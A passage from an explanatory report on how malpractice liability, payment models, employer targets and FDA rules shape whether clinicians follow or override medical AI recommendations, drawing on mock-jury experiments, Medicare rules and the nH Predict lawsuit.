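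## Malpractice liability for following or rejecting AI advice

A skilled radiologist may quickly judge that a spot the software flagged as a bleed is only calcium, and still report a possible bleed. If she dismisses the flag and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can tell a jury that the software flagged the bleed she missed. Fear of a lawsuit can therefore change how a clinician responds to a recommendation without changing her view of the patient's condition.

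### Negligence and the four legal positions

US and German courts analyse malpractice in much the same way, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). The patient must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and that breaching it caused an injury. A duty of care is a legal obligation to treat someone with reasonable care, and it normally exists once a clinician takes on a patient or agrees to read a scan. Courts decide whether the clinician breached it by comparing her conduct with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances.

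Courts once tied the standard of care closely to customary practice, but they now pay more attention to what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. AI advice is part of that knowledge, so a clinician who rejects it may have to explain why. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predicted that doctors will face pressure from malpractice law to defer to software once it diagnoses better than they do.

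A clinician's legal position depends on whether she followed the advice and whether it was right:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The patient receives suitable care and usually has no injury to sue over. | A disease may go untreated, and the AI's output is evidence that the clinician had a warning. |
| **Advice is wrong** | The patient may suffer from needless treatment or a missed disease, and the clinician must defend her reliance on the tool. | The patient avoids the harm and has no reason to sue. |

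A clinician who has sound reasons for overriding AI advice is not necessarily negligent if the decision turns out badly, because she may still have met the standard of care. But jurors know the outcome when they judge her, which can make the disease seem more obvious than it was.

Malpractice claims arise mostly when a clinician harms a patient by following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice, so courts see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the software raised 64 flags, of which 19 were false. A radiologist who dismissed all 19 false flags and one real bleed would have been right in 19 of 20 overrides, but only the patient with the bleed would have grounds to sue.

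Advice can also be right for the patient but depart from standard care, for example by recommending an unusual drug dose. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that US law could discourage doctors from following such advice. Courts tend to favour doctors who keep to established practice, so a doctor who follows an unusual recommendation and harms the patient may have a weak defence. On this view, doctors are legally safest when they follow AI advice that matches what they would have done anyway, which is also the least useful advice.

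### How feared liability lowers the treatment threshold

Without legal concerns, treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease p exceeds C ÷ (B + C), with B the benefit of treating a sick patient and C the cost of treating a healthy one. Now let L be the liability she fears if she misses the disease, on the same scale as B and C. Treating a patient who has the disease then gains B for the patient and spares the clinician L:

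> p × (B + L) > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + L + C)

If B is 9 and C is 1, the threshold without liability is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If L is 10, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

The clinician will therefore follow more flags. Suppose a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 9. Without liability, she would act on it if she had put the chance of disease at 1.2% or more before seeing it. Liability would lower that threshold to about 0.6%.

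Some of these additional treatments do more harm than good. If 100 patients each have a 7% chance of disease, treating them all gives 7 patients a benefit of 9 each, or 63 in total, and harms the other 93 by 1 each. The net harm is 30, but the clinician treats them because 7% is above her new threshold. This is defensive medicine, in which a clinician orders tests or treatment mainly to protect herself from a claim.

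L combines the chance that a missed disease leads to a claim with all the harm the claim would do to the clinician, including any money she pays herself, lost time, stress and damage to her reputation. L can therefore be high even if she is fully insured.

She may also fear a claim for treating someone who was healthy. If M is that feared liability, the threshold becomes (C + M) ÷ (B + L + C + M). With the same figures as before, an M of about 1.1 would raise the threshold back to 10%. Liability leaves the threshold unchanged when M ÷ L equals C ÷ B. For a follow-up scan, M is usually tiny, because few patients sue over a scan that found nothing. For a high dose of chemotherapy, M may be large enough to make the doctor too cautious.

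Fear of liability can also offset a clinician's other mistakes. A radiologist who gives AI predictions too little weight, as those in the chest X-ray experiment did, might put the chance of disease at 20% when the evidence justifies 50%. If B is 2 and C is 1, the threshold for following the flag is 33%, so she would wrongly override it. Adding an L of 3 lowers the threshold to 17%, and she follows the flag. But the lower threshold also applies to flags she has good reason to doubt.

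### Mock juries and missed findings

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that go to trial take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The 1,334 participants, all US adults, read about a radiologist facing a malpractice lawsuit. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

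Bernstein and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes. The table gives four of the results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share siding with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
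| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed the radiologist more often when the AI had found the abnormality. In that version, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff. Bernstein calls the difference an "AI penalty".

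Some of this penalty is reasonable. A radiologist who has received a warning has more reason to look again than one who has not, and the AI's success is some evidence that the bleed was visible. That evidence is weaker if the software often raises false alarms. At the hospital in the earlier example where bleeds were rare, 69% of flags were false, so a radiologist there would have good reason to treat a flag as weak evidence.

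The false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that contain a bleed. In the example of 1,000 scans, 5 of the 936 unflagged scans contained one, a rate of about 0.5%. It makes sense that this figure would help the radiologist's defence, because a bleed overlooked by software that almost never overlooks one was probably hard to see. Bernstein's broader explanation is that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

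Hospitals would need to know the AI's error rates for their own patients to use this defence fairly, because a manufacturer's figure from a different population could be too high or too low and mislead a jury.

The verdicts also allow a rough estimate of how much the AI changes the treatment threshold. If feared liability is proportional to the chance of losing in court, and L is 10 without AI, then L would be about 13 when the AI has flagged the bleed and about 9 when it has not. With B at 9 and C at 1, the threshold would be 5% without AI, 4.3% when the AI flags the bleed and 5.3% when it does not. On these assumptions, the AI penalty changes the threshold much less than the fear of liability that clinicians already had. The effect would be larger if a recorded flag also makes patients more likely to sue or insurers more willing to settle.

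### A second reading

A follow-up experiment tested whether a radiologist can reduce the penalty by working differently. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) reports the results. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

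Nearly 75% of participants who read the first version thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second. The university says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but its own percentages put the increase closer to 40%. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the plaintiff in the earlier experiment when there was no AI, which suggests that a second reading removes most of the penalty. That comparison is loose because the two experiments had different participants and may have asked different questions.

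In the experiment's second version, the radiologist read the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, so participants may have given credit for the extra effort, the independent opinion or both. A version in which the radiologist saw the AI's result first and then read the scan twice would have helped separate these explanations.

Reading twice may also protect the radiologist more than the patient. Veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer first were more likely to keep it, whether it was right or wrong, so a hospital that adopts this order for legal reasons will not necessarily catch more bleeds. Rereading only flagged scans would keep the extra work modest, at 64 more readings per 1,000 scans in the earlier example. However, some hospitals use AI to move suspected bleeds to the front of the queue, and they would have to keep doing this without revealing the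 result before the first reading.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, thinks the legal incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. He told Penn State that if a radiologist disagrees and is wrong, "this will be used against you", and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. This effect would follow from the lower threshold, but neither experiment measured it, since the radiologists didn't choose whether to order tests.

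### When the advice departs from standard care

In the radiology cases, participants knew the correct finding. Treatment decisions are less clear-cut, and the AI may recommend something that most doctors would not do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or a non-standard one. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed.

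Participants judged the doctor's decision more reasonable when the doctor accepted the AI's recommendation of a standard dose than when the doctor rejected it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to their judgments. These results were more favorable to doctors who follow AI advice than Price and colleagues had expected.

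Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians matter because German malpractice cases have no jury, and the judge appoints an independent medical expert whose opinion often decides whether the doctor met the standard of care. In the United States, each side hires its own experts and a jury chooses between them.

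The researchers told participants to assume that the treatment had caused the patient's deterioration, so participants only had to judge whether the doctor had acted reasonably. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
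|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' highest rating as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics fit 6.07.)

In the US ratings, the doctor's rating for either dose was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose. Whether or not the AI agreed, the rating was 0.29 points higher for the standard dose than for the non-standard one. A doctor who gives the standard dose on the AI's advice benefits from both effects. If the AI recommends a non-standard dose, following the advice gains only the first and giving the standard dose gains only the second, so the two choices receive nearly the same rating.

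German physicians were more lenient overall and gave more weight to the AI. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, they rated it as highly as a standard one, but they rated it 0.76 points lower when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. German adults gave less weight to the AI's support, particularly for a non-standard dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups gave credit both for following the AI and for following standard care. The evidence is weaker for the physicians. Their ratings clearly depended on whether the doctor had accepted the advice, but this effect did not differ significantly between standard and non-standard advice. A simpler rule, that following the AI is reasonable, would explain their ratings about as well.

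The researchers also describe accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as statistically equivalent. Their test treats two averages as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among US adults. That margin is generous, since it is larger than the 0.71-point difference in that group between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which the researchers treat as important. The conclusion is still reasonable for US adults, because the difference for non-standard advice was probably no more than 0.4 points in either direction. For German physicians, the data are compatible with ratings up to 0.75 points higher for accepting the advice (95% CI −0.20 to 0.75).

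All the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards finding even the lowest-rated decision reasonable. A difference of half a point on this scale might change few verdicts. The case also described the AI as a routine tool the hospital had already adopted, and participants might be less forgiving of a doctor who followed a new or experimental one.

### From verdicts to physicians' behaviour

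Mock verdicts show how people judge a doctor after a patient is harmed. For these judgements to influence whether a doctor overrides an AI recommendation, she has to anticipate them, believe a claim is likely enough to matter and let that concern affect how she treats the patient. Mock-jury experiments do not test any of these steps.

The verdicts in these experiments may also differ from real ones. Participants read a short description on their own, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. The German physicians came from four university hospitals and may have less forensic experience than court-appointed experts. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that liability risk depends on the probability of harm as well as on the verdict once harm has happened. A doctor who follows accurate advice harms fewer patients, which lowers her risk of a claim even if juries treat acceptance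 and rejection alike.

Older studies of defensive medicine show that doctors respond to legal risk in general. In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists in fields where lawsuits are common, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Doctors who want malpractice reform have a reason to overstate this, and a survey cannot show how often doctors order unnecessary tests.

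*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measures the effect of liability better than the survey does. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their relatives who use the same hospitals can. The study found suggestive evidence that immunity from claims lowers spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability therefore seems to influence treatment, but perhaps less than the survey implies. The study did not involve AI, so it cannot show whether doctors accept more AI flags for fear of being sued.

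No published trial seems to have run the most direct test, which would vary clinicians' legal exposure and compare how often they follow right and wrong AI advice. Physicians' statements suggest that they are concerned about AI liability. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, stated in its position on the 2025 federal AI action plan that liability remains "a top issue for physicians". But the AMA lobbies for physicians, and a doctor worried about liability might follow the AI's advice, document an override more carefully or avoid using the tool.

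L also depends on who pays. In England, a patient harmed in an NHS hospital normally sues the trust that runs it, and NHS Resolution, a public body, handles the claim. A hospital doctor there has less money at stake than a US doctor whom a patient sues personally, although she may still face an investigation and damage to her reputation. US mock-jury results may therefore not predict how English doctors would respond.

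### Who is liable when the software is wrong

A clinician's liability for following wrong advice also depends on whether the patient can sue the company that made the software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one of the few decided cases, a wrongful death claim that reached the Supreme Court of Alabama and involved a tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

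A developer that sells its product as advice can therefore argue that the doctor, who was free to override it, made the final decision. The freedom to override protects patients from software errors, but it can also leave the clinician responsible for them. However, one state's ruling does not bind courts in other states, and the result depended on the terms of one contract. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do.

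The AMA wants new laws to settle who is liable when clinical AI harms patients. Medical Economics reported that in 2023 it sought to limit physicians' liability for using AI in line with "current legal approaches to medical liability". In October 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework argues that physicians should not be relied on to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In such a clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's legal costs, so a vendor can use it to pass the cost of its errors to a hospital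 or practice.

In November, the AMA went further and called for state and federal legislation to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants the law to require AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA says a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for the resulting errors.

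The case for this is strongest where the clinician could not have detected the mistake. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may be unable to check what data the system used. Legal and medical experts also worry about triage software that, without the doctor's knowledge, underestimates how ill a patient is. That doctor has not accepted or overridden any advice, and blaming her would not prevent the next error.

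The case for protecting a physician from malpractice claims is weaker where she could have caught the AI's mistake by looking at the scan or the chart. A physician who is protected whenever she uses a tool as intended has one less reason to check its advice. At an AMA panel, a speaker quoted by Medical Economics said that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", although she also wanted developers to disclose exactly what their tools can do.

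The proposed protection could also favor following AI advice over rejecting it. It covers injuries that an AI product causes, so it would help a physician who followed wrong advice but probably not one who rejected right advice. The law would reduce M, the feared liability for needless treatment, but not L. With B at 9, C at 1, L at 10 and M at 1.1, removing M would lower the threshold from 10% to 5%. Physicians would then follow more AI flags, including more false ones. A law that also protected physicians who recorded a sensible reason for an override would avoid this bias, but courts would have to distinguish sensible reasons from formulaic ones.

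Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well AI systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in software whose workings they cannot inspect. The AMA would hold hospitals responsible for products they require physicians to use. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. It is objecting to regulation more than to liability, but the objection concerns the performance data that a clinician or patient would need to prove a product was at fault.

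Injured patients could go uncompensated if lawmakers protect physicians without making developers easier to sue. If a law shielded physicians and courts followed the reasoning in the Alabama case, a patient might have no one to claim against. The AMA's insurance requirement would ensure that a developer could pay damages, but the patient would still have to prove that the developer was liable.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

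The European Union has made claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

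A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong recommendation would not normally prove a defect, because software with a stated sensitivity of 90% will miss one bleed in ten even when it works as described. A court might find a defect if the software missed four in ten, or if the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe.

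Patients would struggle to prove such faults without access to the manufacturer's data. Courts can therefore order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and they must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else, such as a doctor who failed to notice an obvious error, also contributed to the harm, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. Another provision prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A licence like the one in Alabama would therefore not be a complete defence, but the manufacturer could still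 argue that a tool sold as an aid to doctors was as safe as anyone should expect.

The directive does not replace national negligence law, so a European patient can still sue a clinician who unreasonably followed or rejected advice. It lets patients also sue the manufacturer, but mainly when the AI was wrong. If the software correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, the product was not defective and the patient's claim is against the radiologist or her hospital. Like the AMA's proposal, the directive may ease clinicians' fear of following wrong advice more than their fear of rejecting correct advice. The size of this effect will depend on whether patients who can sue a manufacturer stop suing clinicians, and the first cases under the new rules are probably years away.

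## Payment and employer incentives

Money, like the fear of a lawsuit, can change how a clinician responds to a recommendation without changing her view of the patient. The effect depends on whether the payment is for using the AI tool or for the care it recommends.

Suppose an insurer pays a hospital $50 each time software analyses a head scan. The hospital earns the $50 whether the radiologist confirms or dismisses the software's flag, so the fee gives the hospital a reason to buy and run the software but not to want radiologists to agree with it. However, if a flag calls for a follow-up scan, the hospital is paid for that scan only if the radiologist agrees.

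A fee for use can still affect overrides indirectly. It may encourage the hospital to run the software on patients who are unlikely to have a bleed, which lowers the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. In the earlier example, PPV fell from 70% to 31% when bleeds became rarer, so radiologists should then override more often.

### How revenue changes the treatment threshold

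The treatment threshold, C ÷ (B + C), also applies to a follow-up test, where C includes radiation and worry. Let R be the clinician's financial gain from the test, on the same scale as B and C. She receives R whether or not the patient has the disease:

> p × B + R > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > (C − R) ÷ (B + C)

If B is 9 and C is 1, the threshold without revenue is 10%. An R of 0.5 offsets half the cost of agreeing with a false flag and lowers the threshold to 5%.

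A feared liability of 10 had the same effect in the previous section, but revenue can lower the threshold further. Liability for a missed disease arises only if the patient has the disease, so it can never reduce the threshold to zero. Every test brings in revenue, whether or not the patient has the disease. If R reaches 1 in this example, the threshold is zero and the clinician gains by agreeing with every flag, however doubtful.

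R is negative if the clinician's practice has to pay for the test. An R of −0.5 raises the threshold to 15%, so patients with a 12% chance of disease go without a test that would be worthwhile for them.

R may be large for an employer and close to zero for a salaried doctor. R also depends on how much a doctor values money relative to her patient's welfare, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

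### Who gains under each payment model

| Payment model | AI recommends another scan | AI recommends a cheaper drug | AI recommends earlier discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Whoever performs and reads the scan gains. | The patient and insurer gain. A clinic that earns a percentage of the drug's price loses. | The insurer gains and the hospital loses, if the hospital charges by the day. |
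| Fixed payment per patient | The organisation receiving the payment loses, unless the scan prevents costlier care. | The organisation gains if the payment has to cover drugs. | The organisation gains if it pays for the stay by the day. |
| Shared savings | The scanner's owner earns a fee, but the group loses part of its savings bonus. | The group gains if the drug counts towards its spending. | The group gains if the insurer pays for the stay by the day. |
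| Quality targets | The clinician gains if the scan counts towards a target. | The clinician gains only if a target covers prescribing. | The hospital gains if it has a target for length of stay, but may lose if the patient has to return. |

Contract details can reverse these incentives. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older and some disabled people, generally pays clinics the average price of a drug they infuse plus a nominal 6%. A $1,000 drug brings in $60 above its average price and a $100 drug only $6, so a clinic can earn less by accepting advice to switch to the cheaper one.

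Medicare pays hospitals a single amount for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and severity of illness, according to *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*. If a doctor accepts an AI recommendation to discharge a patient on day four instead of day five, the hospital that employs the doctor saves money, but the doctor loses a fee if they bill Medicare for each daily visit.

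Under shared savings, a group of doctors and hospitals called an accountable care organisation keeps part of the difference if its patients cost less than expected. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports that 75% of the 476 organisations in its main programme earned such payments for 2024, totalling $4.1 billion. That averages over $11 million for each organisation that earned a payment, but a doctor's financial stake in one decision can be tiny. If a scan costs Medicare $200 and the organisation keeps half of any savings, ordering the scan costs the organisation $100, or 33 cents for each of 300 doctors sharing the bonus equally, while the practice that performs the scan collects the whole $200.

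Singh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their heart failure patient, whose clinician overrides a recommendation to start a drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist. Under fee-for-service, the referral produces billable visits and nobody pays a penalty for the delay. If the organisation is paid for reaching good outcomes quickly, starting the drug is also the profitable choice. They infer that a clinician who still overrides must have a reason other than payment, often a lack of skill. This inference holds only if the organisation's incentive reaches the clinician, and a nurse practitioner on a fixed salary may notice neither the referral revenue nor the outcome payment. Their paper has no data on how payment affects overrides.

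Quality targets may reward paperwork. One Medicare measure checks whether a colonoscopy report documents the recommended ten-year follow-up interval after a normal result. A doctor could satisfy it by accepting an AI prompt to record the interval, regardless of what follow-up the patient later received. CMS proposed dropping this measure in *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026) and noted that another colonoscopy measure is closer to clinical outcomes. Hospitals also lose two percentage points of their annual payment increase if they do not report outpatient quality data, which encourages reporting rather than good results.

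Medicare is also extending payment for results to more specialists. A mandatory five-year programme covering heart failure and low back pain starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). For back pain, an AI tool that recommends more scans could raise a clinic's fee income but worsen its record on cost.

### How Medicare pays for AI

Medicare pays for AI differently in doctors' offices, outpatient departments and inpatient wards. Since 1992 it has paid doctors for each service under a physician fee schedule (CMS, 2026). Some AI services, such as software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, have their own billing codes. The schedule gives each service a number of units and multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. For most doctors, the conversion factor will fall from about $33.40 to $32.63 in 2027 (Blake, 2026, *New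 Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors*), so a service worth two units will pay about $65.26 instead of $66.80. The cut applies whether or not AI recommended the service, so it barely changes the incentive to accept a particular recommendation.

Another change in the 2027 schedule could matter more. When a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, Medicare will pay 20% less for the cheaper of the two. If software flags a suspicious mole and the doctor removes a sample at the same visit, she will earn less than under the old rule. She might override the flag, or accept it and ask the patient to come back another day.

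In July 2026, CMS proposed a new payment category for hospital outpatient care called "Software as a Medical Service". It covers software that analyses patient data to produce a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation, according to *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (Becker's, 2026). The proposal would put 36 billing codes in the category and move 21 that already have separate payments into temporary groups at roughly their 2026 rates. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls this a "holding pen" while CMS works out a permanent method. CMS also proposed using the physician fee schedule to pay for laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*.

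The same outpatient proposal would have changed payment for care that AI may recommend, by cutting the rate for scans without contrast dye at many off-campus hospital departments to what a doctor's office would receive. CMS expected this to reduce Medicare spending by about $260 million in the first year. A lower rate reduces R for a follow-up scan, while the software category only affects the reward for running the AI. *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that CMS issued the final rule in early November and softened some of the changes that hospitals opposed. The final terms may therefore differ from the July proposal.

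The single payment a hospital receives for an inpatient stay normally has to cover any AI it uses. Medicare can temporarily add a new-technology payment, generally up to 65% of the technology's cost, but only when the stay costs more than the standard payment. Medicare offers this extra payment for Bayesian Health's sepsis device, the successor to TREWS, which gives hospitals a reason to use the device whether or not doctors agree with its alerts. If a doctor accepts an alert and diagnoses sepsis in a patient admitted with pneumonia, the hospital may also receive a higher payment for the stay, because that amount depends on diagnosis and severity.

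Medicare is making these additional payments harder to obtain. Some products with a special FDA status could previously qualify by showing only that they were costly, but CMS is ending that option, according to the California Hospital Association (2026). Manufacturers will also have to show that a product is new and substantially improves care. An alert's effect on care will probably depend on whether clinicians act on it, so a company may need evidence that clinicians accept its alerts as well as evidence that the alerts are accurate.

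It is unclear how much any of these payments has changed the use of AI. Billing records alone can mislead, because a hospital may start billing for a tool it was already using. The records also do not show whether a clinician followed the tool's advice.

### Productivity targets and compliance dashboards

Employers can pass their own incentives on to clinicians through bonuses, targets and performance reviews. Many US doctors earn more when they bill for more services, so time spent checking advice costs them money. Suppose a radiologist has a target of 20 scans an hour and needs three additional minutes to decide whether a possible bleed flagged by AI is only calcium. She could read another scan in that time. The target encourages her to accept the flag if reporting the possible bleed and recommending follow-up takes a few seconds, but to dismiss it if accepting it means phoning the emergency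 department and waiting for an answer.

Dashboards that show how often each clinician follows the AI can also do harm. At most 26% of alerts from version 2 of Epic's sepsis model were correct in the four-hospital-system comparison. If a hospital required doctors to accept half of such alerts, a doctor who judged 100 alerts without error would have to accept at least 24 that she knew were wrong. A dashboard would be safer if it showed clinicians which of their overrides reviewers judged appropriate.

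### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over limits on departing from an algorithm involves UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth has software called nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member. The insurer saves money when a patient goes home earlier, while a facility that charges by the day loses income.

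In November 2023 the news outlet STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is about five hours. Even if staff only had to meet the target on average, they would have had to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota the same month, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. That figure does not show how often the predictions were wrong, because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the complaint, and those with the strongest cases are probably more likely to do so. However, frail patients who do not appeal may also have needed more care.

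UnitedHealth replied that the lawsuit has no merit. It said the software guides staff in telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. He let the families pursue claims that the company broke its contract, because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the software had replaced anyone's judgement, and the case moved on to gathering evidence.

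The insurer's staff were the ones under pressure to follow nH Predict, so the case is not direct evidence about doctors treating patients. A treating doctor could disagree with the predicted date, but that would not require the insurer to keep paying. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay but cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone. That rule protects patients only if the staff reviewing a case can override the prediction without missing a target.

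### Cost, practicality and the missing evidence

Clinicians may also reject advice because it costs the patient or the health system too much. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians drafted plans for 200 written cases, with one physician per case. They then saw an AI's recommendations and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, but physicians "selectively filtered" the advice instead of adopting all of it.

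Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that doctors have limited time and resources, so they spread tests over several visits and ration those that are unlikely to help. A language model can list every possible test without facing these limits. They also cite earlier research in which language models recommended more expensive care than doctors did, and doctors' plans were more practical.

This is a plausible reason for filtering, but the study did not measure it. Nobody had to pay for the tests in these written cases. In the clearest example of filtering, a physician accepted several suggested tests for a suspected thyroid disorder but refused, on clinical grounds, to start treatment before the results came back. The scoring also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, so a physician who sensibly left out an expensive test could lose marks.

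Research that isolates the effect of payment on overrides is hard to find. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, but such bonuses are very different from a fee for ordering another scan.

A better study would randomly assign clinics to pay doctors either a salary or a fee for each service, with the same AI tool in both groups. The tool would make some recommendations that raise a clinic's income, such as ordering another scan, and some that lower it, such as cancelling one. In a random sample of visits, the tool would record its advice without showing it, so researchers could see what doctors do without it. Independent experts who did not know how each doctor was paid would judge whether the advice was right.

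If payment influences overrides, doctors paid per service should accept more of the advice that raises their income, and less of the advice that lowers it, than salaried doctors do. Counting right and wrong advice separately would show whether patients gain or lose. Cases where the AI's recommendation is hidden from the doctor would provide a baseline, because doctors paid per service may order more scans even without AI.

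Medicare's proposed payment cut for scans away from the main hospital campus would allow a cheaper study if it takes effect. The proposal exempts certain rural hospitals, so researchers could compare how often AI flags lead to follow-up scans at affected and exempt departments, before and after the change. Rural hospitals differ in other ways, which could distort the comparison. The cut would also reduce hospitals' income more directly than doctors', so the study would mainly test whether employers pass their incentives on to doctors.

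## How the US FDA assesses clinician reliance before marketing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can examine how clinicians rely on software before it goes on sale, but only if the software counts as a medical device. Much of the software that clinicians override most often does not count as one.

### Which software the FDA reviews

In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA (2026) explains the exemption in guidance that it revised on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

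1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

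Software that looks for bleeding on a head scan fails the first criterion, however well its output is explained. Software that interprets a stream of measurements also fails. For example, the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

The FDA reads the third criterion as excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. Its 2022 guidance expected software to offer more than one recommendation, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley. The 2026 version is more permissive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices, a policy it calls "enforcement discretion". This is weaker than an exemption because the FDA could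 withdraw it without a change in the law.

| Example from the guidance | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that distinguishes types of stroke on a scan | Device | It analyses an image. |
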